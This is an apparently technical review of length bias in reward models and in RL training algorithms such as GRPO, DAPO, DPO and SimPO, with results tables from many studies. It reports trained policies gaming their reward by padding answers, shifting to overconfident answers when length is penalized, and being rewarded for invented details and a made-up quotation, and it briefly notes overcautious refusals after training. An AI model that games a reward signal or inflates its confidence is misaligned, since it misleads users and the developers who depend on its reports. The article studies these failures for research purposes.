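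These tests suggest that part of the preference for length is legitimate and that the rest varies greatly between models. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where researchers can check whether an answer is right. For advice, explanations and other open-ended requests, they rely on a judge to decide whether the extra words were worth reading, and the judge may have a length bias too.

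## Correcting reward models for length, and what the corrections miss

Developers can correct a reward model for length by changing the preference pairs it learns from, separating length from quality while it learns, adjusting its scores afterwards, editing its internal signals, or subtracting a length penalty while the policy trains. Most of these corrections weaken the link between length and score, but few researchers have measured enough to tell whether the trained policy then gives better answers.

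### Changing the preference data

If longer answers win more often in the preference data, an obvious remedy is to balance the pairs by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was, in steps of ten tokens. If the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300. In the balanced data, always choosing the longer answer is right only half the time.

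They tried two other remedies. Random pairing took answers that had lost their original comparisons, paired each with an answer to a different prompt, and labelled the on-topic answer as preferred, which added 25% more data. Truncation kept about half the pairs, based on how confident an earlier reward model had been about them.

The last column of the table shows how often AI judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those from standard training.

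| Data and remedy | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation with length | Average tokens after policy training | Preferred to standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, no remedy | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT, balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | Training failed | – |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT, truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack, no remedy | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
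| Stack, balancing | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack, truncation | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD, no remedy | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| RLCD, balancing | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD, truncation | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the reward model then did barely better than chance, which suggests it had learned little except length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed and the answers got worse. Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the policy's answers were shorter than the starting model's, which averaged 203 tokens, and the judges still preferred them to the longer answers from standard training.

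The reward model's test results predicted these outcomes poorly. On Stack, balancing lowered accuracy by eight points but produced a better policy. On RLCD, random pairing lowered the correlation with length and kept accuracy at 80%, but the policy's answers were longer and did worse with the judges than under standard training.

A later replication of balancing on WebGPT, by Bu and colleagues (2025), was also discouraging. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the results, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but the policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens to 125. An AI judge preferred these shorter answers 25% of the time and the uncorrected policy's answers 45% of the time.

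### Separating length from quality during training

ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, leaves the preference data unchanged and gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training aims to make one head's scores correlate with length and to remove that correlation from the other's. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other, called the quality head.

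According to Lamparth and colleagues, this brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero with little loss of accuracy, and the resulting policies scored better than uncorrected ones at the same length. Two replications were less favorable. Bu and colleagues found no advantage on WebGPT, but they compared policies at the same training step, when ODIN's answers were shorter. In the other replication, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, so the training may have failed.

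Bu and colleagues also found that balancing and a two-head model each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Their own version therefore keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. An answer could then earn credit for length when the prompt asks for a travel plan, but not when it asks about closing time. In results from a single training run, an AI judge preferred this version's answers to the uncorrected policy's by 37% to 28%, and they were shorter (228 tokens against 261).

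Shen and colleagues' 2023 method uses a small extra model to absorb the length bias during training, then discards that model. Human judges preferred answers from the resulting policy to those from the uncorrected one 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

Wang and colleagues use causal regularization to push a reward model towards passing their causal test, which requires an answer's score to stay the same when only its length changes. During training, they penalize the model when its internal representations are distributed differently for answers of different lengths. Matching distributions are necessary for passing the test but not sufficient. If lengthening raised the scores of half the answers and lowered the scores of the other half by the same amount, the overall distribution of scores could stay the same even though every score had changed.

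*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also corrects the reward model during training. On RM-Bench, the corrected model's scores had the lowest correlation with length of all the methods compared, but it was still 0.47.

### Fitting the length effect and subtracting it

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so Huang and colleagues proposed correcting the scores of a finished one:

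corrected score = r(x, y) − γ × f(length of y).

Here f is the average score of answers of about that length. Locally weighted regression estimates it by fitting a smooth curve that gives nearby lengths the most weight. Setting γ to 1 subtracts the whole estimated effect. Suppose 100-word answers score 1.0 on average and 300-word answers score 2.0. A 100-word answer with a score of 1.5 falls to 0.5, while a 300-word answer with a score of 2.2 falls to 0.2, so the short answer now ranks higher.

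The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers are better on average, the method also subtracts reward they deserve. Even so, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by an average of 2.9 points across 33 models.

*Bias Fitting*, by Zhao and colleagues, also estimates a non-linear curve, but trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with it. They found that an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond about 100 tokens, so subtracting the same amount for every token would penalize long answers too much. In all seven settings they reported, the policy's answers became shorter and its length-adjusted win rate rose.

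### Editing the model's internal signals

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues compared these lists, taken from the model's final layer, for long and short answers to the same prompts. The average difference between them gives a direction v associated with length. For an answer with internal state h, the correction is

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

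where v has length one. This removes the part of h that lies along v, and the model calculates the score from what remains.

Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons instead. Using 500 test examples, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the user's words, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scored an answer, they replaced the activity of each of these neurons with its median value, so that differences in the five features would affect the score less. They edited less than 2% of the neurons.

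They compared it with locally weighted regression and with a penalty of 0.001 points per character. The table gives results for the reward model FsfairX, then for a Llama-3-8B policy trained with DPO on pairs that FsfairX labelled.

| Correction | Accuracy when the longer answer was better | Accuracy when the shorter answer was better | Policy's average answer length (characters) | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
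|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 2,368 | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 1,881 | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 1,929 | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Neuron editing | 95.3% | 78.0% | 2,345 | 51.2% | 39.5% |

Neuron editing barely changed how the reward model treated length, and the policy's answers were only 1% shorter. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that it avoids a trade-off between the two kinds of pair, but the simpler corrections lost less than two points of accuracy on one kind and gained at least seven on the other.

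However, locally weighted regression overcorrected on RM-Bench. Reward-model accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88% to 60% when the better answer did. Average accuracy across the benchmark stayed at 71%, so the average alone would not show that a preference for elaborate answers had become a preference for plain ones.

### Penalizing length while the policy trains

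Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract a penalty from the reward. Unlike the Kenyan news site's 500-word cap, which did not affect shorter articles, a penalty usually applies to every token. Singhal and colleagues used

reward = r(x, y) + (1 − length / N) × σ,

where N is the starting model's average length and σ is the typical spread of rewards. If N is 100 tokens, a 200-token answer loses one σ and a 50-token answer gains half of one.

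On WebGPT and Stack, rewards did not rise during training with this penalty. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the judges preferred them to those from standard training only 44% of the time. Leaving long answers out of training worked only on WebGPT, where it cut the average to 127 tokens and the judges were almost evenly split. Singhal and colleagues take these failures as further evidence that the policy had little besides length to improve.

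More recent training methods can do better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, doubled the Qwen3-8B model's average answer from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain that extra length cannot explain.

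The strength of a correction matters as much as its form. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a policy on scores from a frozen critic, a model that rates answers and does not change during training, and tested the policy on competition mathematics. The critic favored short answers.

| Strength of the length correction | Change in answer length |
|---|---|
| None | −35.2% |
| Weaker partial correction | −4.2% |
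| Stronger partial correction | +12.8% |
| Full | +33.6% |

Answers became shorter with no correction and longer, by about the same amount, with a full correction, which should have made length irrelevant. Neither shorter nor longer answers were more likely to be correct, so the policy was exploiting length in both cases.

### Why a correction can pass its test and still fail

Researchers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They check whether the corrected scores still correlate with length, or whether the reward model still picks the better answer. But the policy learns from scores on its own answers, which may differ from the test answers and change during training.

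In the simplest correction, researchers estimate how strongly the score depends on length in the test set and subtract that amount. This removes the measured dependence by construction, so checking for it in the same test set will always give zero. Researchers can't learn from this check how the score depends on length in the policy's answers, or which other features the policy will exploit once length no longer raises the score.

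Suppressing length may push a language model towards flattery or a confident tone, because reward models often favor these too. Lamparth and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution. Something similar happened with human writers on Kindle Unlimited, where paying by the page ended the gain from splitting books but made padding them profitable.

Their proof that ordinary tests can miss this uses a simplified setting. Each answer has three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them together, although only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set the three features are uncorrelated, but in the starting model's answers they need not be. If each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the correction changes the optimal policy's average for either of the other features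 by

−(the feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers) / β.

If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length also improves quality, and the correction loses that improvement. The table shows four starting models, with β set to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
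|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the middle two rows. It would rise if longer answers were less confident, and the definition of substitution covers either change.

The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in all four rows, so any score that researchers calculate from the test set must be identical too, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it. Adding more kinds of answer would not remove the problem.

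This shows that a test can fail to distinguish the outcomes, not that it usually does. The proof also depends on the test answers differing from the starting model's. If the answers come from the starting model, researchers who know β can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers the starting model rarely gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing the quality and other features of answers from policies trained with and without the correction. This is true almost by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. The comparison is hard to make in practice because developers lack a trustworthy measure of quality for open-ended requests.

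### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To look for substitution in actual training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the reward

r(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100.

The experiment used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. It set λ to 0 (no penalty), 4 or 8, with four training runs at each setting, each with a different random seed. It then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also output a probability that the answer was correct.

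| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers as intended and did not affect MMLU scores, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Stated confidence rose by four points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them.

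Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy saved tokens by dropping expressions of doubt. Reward models tend to score these badly, so dropping them would both reduce the length penalty and improve the score. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence during training. It is also not obvious that dropping doubts would make a model forget facts. They did not check whether the penalized models refused more questions, though they think refusals are an unlikely explanation.

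The penalties were also severe. At λ = 4, an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by four points. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer would have to be good enough to win 98% of the votes to make up for that. At λ = 8, it would need more than 99.9%. Answers had grown little without a penalty. The λ = 4 penalty roughly cancelled that growth, and its effect on TriviaQA was not statistically significant. The λ = 8 penalty pushed answers 11% below the starting model's length. The experiment therefore shows that a heavy penalty can do serious damage, but not that a penalty just strong enough to prevent growth does.

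The size of the fall is also very uncertain. Across the four runs at λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29% to 52%. Flattery, measured by how often the model abandoned an answer when a user questioned it, showed no clear change.

Other studies make substitution more plausible. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty like Singhal's to three other models. The policies' win rate still fell late in training, and their answers included overcautious refusals, which the penalty did nothing to prevent. In a separate audit of the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, researchers changed answers without changing their length. The reward model scored answers higher when they included invented supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, while an AI judge preferred answers without them.

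### Correlations across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues also retested locally weighted regression, using answers to general instructions from AlpacaEval and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. On the general instructions, the correction almost eliminated length bias by one measure. The average size of the correlation between score and length, with all prompts pooled, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

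But pooling prompts can hide a bias that the correction itself creates. In the invented example below, the reward model has no length bias within either prompt, but the travel plans are longer and score higher. The correction fits a straight line to all four answers, then subtracts the line's slope, about 0.0069 points, for each word in an answer.

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
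|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 300 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Travel plan | 400 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Trick question | 50 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Trick question | 150 | 1 | −0.03 |

After the correction, the pooled correlation between reward and length is zero, but the shorter answer to each prompt scores 0.69 higher than an equally good longer one. A policy trained on this reward would learn to shorten its answers even when that doesn't improve them.

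The actual correlations within prompts changed as follows. The probe is Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a length direction from the reward model's internal state.

| Reward model | General instructions: original | After regression | After probe | Mathematics: original | After regression | After probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
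| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Regression made the correlation between length and reward stronger, whether positive or negative, on three of the five models for general instructions and four of the five for mathematics. It worked best on DeBERTa, an old model with a strong length bias, and did the most harm to models that had little bias left to correct. The probe did better, probably because it learns from long and short answers to the same prompt.

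The effects on the chosen answers were smaller. When an AI judge compared answers to general instructions chosen with and without regression, regression's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, with two reward models significantly below 50% and two above. In mathematics, regression had its largest effect on the AllenAI model, lowering the accuracy of its chosen answers from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe's win rate was above 51% for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model.

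Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so the method that did better in this comparison was their own. They also tested the regression at one fixed strength, as Huang and colleagues did in their main tests, although users can adjust γ. A weaker setting might have avoided some of the overcorrection.

### What would show that a correction works

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to rule out bias substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these, including Fein and colleagues' probe, comes from the retest above. Another twelve reported better answers from the corrected policy but did not track other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's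 confidence.

Some of the twelve corrections may still have succeeded completely, and a developer might gladly accept a slightly more confident tone in exchange for a large gain in quality. But a lower correlation or a higher win rate cannot show whether that exchange happened.

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a correction by its effect on a policy. Researchers would train a policy briefly with and without the correction, or have each version of the reward model choose among many answers. They would then compare the resulting answers on quality as well as length, confidence and flattery, and repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, since it might then score the same faults highly.

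They also recommend reporting how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks answers as before, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. Any change in the policy's behavior might then come from weaker training rather than from removing the bias.

When a correction lowers quality, researchers can try subtracting only part of the length effect. If a partial correction improves quality, the full one was too strong. If no partial correction helps, length probably contained useful information that the correction removed.

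Lamparth and colleagues' own experiments do not meet all of these standards. Their GRPO experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single AI judge graded the TriviaQA answers. Their retest of regression did not measure confidence or flattery, so they cannot tell whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection. The proposed tests also cover only the features researchers choose to measure. A policy could pass tests of length, confidence and flattery while learning to add invented details, which the audit found Skywork-Llama-8B rewards.

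## Reward per answer or per token: length effects inside training algorithms

A training algorithm can lengthen answers even when the reward does not depend on length. A language model usually receives one reward for a whole answer, but training adjusts the probability of every token in it, so the algorithm needs a rule for spreading the reward over the tokens. Some common rules weight each token differently depending on the length of the answer, and correcting the reward model does not change this.

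The effect is easiest to isolate in mathematics, where the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Software checks the answer, so there is no reward model to introduce a length bias. Developers also often drop the KL penalty, because the checker stays reliable however far the policy moves from the starting model. Without the penalty, answer length can change more freely during training.

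### How GRPO divides a reward

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train its reasoning model R1. For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer and applies the result to every token, which makes the token more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

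Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. GRPO pushes each token down by 0.01 in the short answer and by 0.001 in the long one. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the policy therefore learns to avoid short wrong answers more than long ones, so its wrong answers tend to get longer.

For correct answers the effect is reversed. With an advantage of +1, each token gains 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so training favors shorter answers. Kindle Unlimited's flat fee similarly favored short books, since a page of a short book earned more than a page of a long one.

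The overall effect on length depends on which answers dominate training. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO would favor shorter answers if it trained only on correct ones, and longer answers if it trained only on wrong ones. Normally it trains on both, and their total advantages cancel out. In the group of 16, the advantages of the four correct answers add up to about 6.9, and those of the twelve wrong ones to about −6.9. So Liu, Yin and colleagues, in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), think the bias has little effect on ordinary GRPO.

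### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides each answer's loss by a constant instead of by the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Under both, answers got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same, so most of the extra length under GRPO was waste. But Dr. GRPO makes two changes, and this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from dropping the division by length.

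DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, also wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the training algorithm may have caused some of the increase in length.

They also found the same division in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't include it. They guess that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where every block of text has the same length, so dividing by length is harmless. If so, the programmers rewarded long wrong answers by accident.

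Dropping the division has a cost. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review, notes that it makes training updates more variable.

Removing GRPO's division by answer length can also lengthen answers. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a vision model to find objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, so the division pushed the model toward listing fewer objects. The developers switched to Dr. GRPO to remove that pressure.

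Liu, Yin and colleagues found a similar problem in GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Both algorithms discard some updates that would change probabilities too much, but GSPO discards whole answers, and in practice more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate training, and dividing by length favors the short ones. When the researchers trained the same model with identical settings, its answers got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

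Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. The table compares the two on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

| Model | Algorithm | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
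| Qwen3-30B | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The choice of training problems also affected length. A vision-language model's answers got shorter when researchers trained it with GSPO on one set of questions, but got longer when they added harder mathematics problems.

### Averaging over all tokens

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a group and divides by the total number of tokens. The table applies the three rules to the two wrong answers, using 1,000 as Dr. GRPO's constant and assuming that DAPO averages over only these two answers.

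| Rule | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 | −1 |
| DAPO | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09 | −0.91 |

GRPO gives the two answers equal weight, while the other rules give every token equal weight. Yu and colleagues had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO failed to discourage because it gives each token in a long answer little weight.

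DAPO also penalizes overlong answers directly. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480, the maximum length. An answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5. Since a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a correct answer at the maximum length scores 0. Unlike a penalty on every token, this one doesn't reward the model for shortening answers that are already under 16,384 tokens.

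Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time, training a 32-billion-parameter model and testing it on AIME 2024.

| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the maximum length | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Average over all tokens | 42% |
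| Skip problems with all answers correct or all wrong | 50% |

Averaging over all tokens added only one point, about a third of a problem on a 30-problem exam. Yu and colleagues value it mainly because it made training more stable and length grew in a healthier way. The two changes to the treatment of overlong answers together added nine points. Before those changes, a sound solution could get a bad score just for exceeding the length limit. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes.

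Averaging over all tokens has its own length bias. If wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the wrong answers as a group get twice the weight of the correct ones. The two groups would balance if the lengths were equal. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that averages over tokens separately among the correct and the wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each group. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and coding tests at the end of training.

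| Model and training problems | Average per answer (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO set | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris set | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO set | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris set | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule came first in three of the four settings, but only once by more than half a point. Neither of the older rules was consistently better. On both problem sets, the Qwen2.5 model's peak score during training was higher with averaging over all tokens than with GRPO's division. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its answers varying more in length, which makes GRPO's division more harmful. Qwen3's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones by a wider margin, which does more harm when every token counts equally.

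### Summing and averaging in DPO and SimPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a different problem, because it doesn't divide its implicit reward by the answer's length. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model, and the logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

If training makes every token 1% more likely, a 100-token answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as before, and a 300-token answer almost 20 times as likely. With β at 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.1 and 0.3. If people preferred the longer answer, a tiny change to the probability of each of its tokens is enough to satisfy the training objective. *TAB-PO* (2026) argues that, without a correction, long outputs carry more weight in preference training because they have more tokens, which biases the model toward length. The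 same effect should count against long answers that people rejected, so summing over tokens probably lengthens answers most when the preference data already favors longer ones.

Even a slight tendency for preferred answers to be longer in the training data can make a model write much longer answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used a set of conversations and a set of summaries. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO training, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

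DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on the trained model's own answers. A check on the training data alone would therefore have missed the bias. The percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.55 to 0.68, close to those that Singhal and colleagues found in separate reward models.

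To correct it, Park and colleagues subtract α points from the reward for each token. In DPO this amounts to adding

α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

to the difference between the two implicit rewards. Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun, so all implicit rewards are zero. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the added term is 0.5, and the model already predicts a 62% chance that people prefer it. Training then has less to correct and pushes less hard than it would from 50%. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the prediction is 38% and training pushes harder.

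This kept answers much closer to their original length. With the same β, the change in win rate was not statistically significant. Raising β also shortens answers, but among models with similar average lengths, those with the length term and a low β had win rates up to about 20 percentage points higher on conversations and 15 on summaries than those that relied on a higher β alone. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its known preference for long ones could not have produced a gain at equal length.

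Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of its first pass through the data, when its answers were already nearly twice their original length. With the length term, the win rate kept improving through two passes. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO first learns to write longer answers and then fails to pick up subtler qualities.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another modification of DPO shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

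Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the sum with an average. Their reward is

β × (logarithm of the answer's probability) / (number of tokens).

The method no longer compares the answer with the starting model, so dividing by the number of tokens matters a great deal. If every token has a probability of one half, the logarithm of the answer's probability is −6.9 for a 10-token answer and −13.9 for a 20-token one, so a method that used this sum would have to inflate the longer answer's probability a great deal to rank it first. The average per token is −0.69 for both answers.

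On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate was 15.1% with DPO, 17.4% with Park and colleagues' length term and 21.5% with SimPO. SimPO also requires the preferred answer to win by a minimum margin, so dividing by length may not explain the whole gain. However, Meng and colleagues report that removing this division from SimPO led to longer and worse answers.

DPO does not always lengthen answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, started with an average answer length of 1,899 on the same benchmark. The average was 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO.

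Dividing by length therefore causes a bias in GRPO but helps prevent one in SimPO. In GRPO, the reward comes from outside the model being trained, and the division only changes how strongly it affects each token. In SimPO, the reward is calculated from the tokens' probabilities, so without the division it would depend on the number of tokens.

### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek's format for R1-Zero puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so someone who asks when the library closes might see an eight-word answer that followed 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

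People comparing two answers usually vote on the visible part, so length bias in their votes should mainly affect that part. GRPO divides by the length of the whole output, which in a reasoning model is usually mostly reasoning. The resulting bias could make the reasoning much longer without changing what the user reads. Unnecessary reasoning uses computing power and makes the user wait, and many services charge for reasoning tokens. The lengths in the GRPO experiments cover the whole output, so they don't show how much the visible answers grew.

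### Length targets and penalties for reasoning models

Developers can also control the length of reasoning through the reward. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to follow a length limit stated in the prompt by rewarding it for both accuracy and keeping to the limit. Users can then choose how much accuracy to give up to save computation. At equal reasoning lengths, their 1.5-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024.

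The South Korean company Naver adopted the method for a commercial model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver first trained the model for about 300 steps to hit exact targets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, then for about 100 steps to stay under a maximum. An exact target, like the 32 pages of a Dickens instalment, rewards filling the space left after an early finish. A maximum removes that reward, so Naver used it to shorten the reasoning where possible.

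Other methods penalize length without setting a target. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several of them. One, RLOO-LP, reduces the reward for a correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same problem. A hard problem that always needs long reasoning is therefore not at a disadvantage. Another, ALP, uses

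reward = correctness − c × tokens × share of attempts that were correct,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose c is 0.0001 and an answer has 5,000 tokens. If the model always solves the problem, the answer loses 0.5. If it succeeds once in 16 attempts, the answer loses only 0.03. The model learns to be brief on easy problems and keeps room to work on hard ones.

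Nohara and colleagues also tried GFPO, which trains only on the shortest answers in each group. When they kept the shortest 8 of 16, the model's answers became longer than with no length control. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong answers from training, so nothing discouraged the model from writing them. This explanation is untested, but it fits the example of the two wrong answers, where discouraging a long wrong answer less strongly also favors longer answers.

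Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 without GRPO's division by length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, lists Kimi k1.5's training method among several that omit this step.

### When longer reasoning helps

All of these corrections would be a mistake if longer reasoning reliably improved accuracy. LUSPO's results support this objection, since answers grew by at least half and accuracy rose on both exams. A short limit could stop a model from checking its work or trying a second approach.

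Nohara and colleagues tested the objection more directly by training three small models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, with penalties of different strengths. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the largest model solved 24.7% of problems when its answers ran to about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and its answers grew past 12,000. The pattern remained when they doubled the space available for answers during testing, so running out of room doesn't fully explain why the long answers failed.

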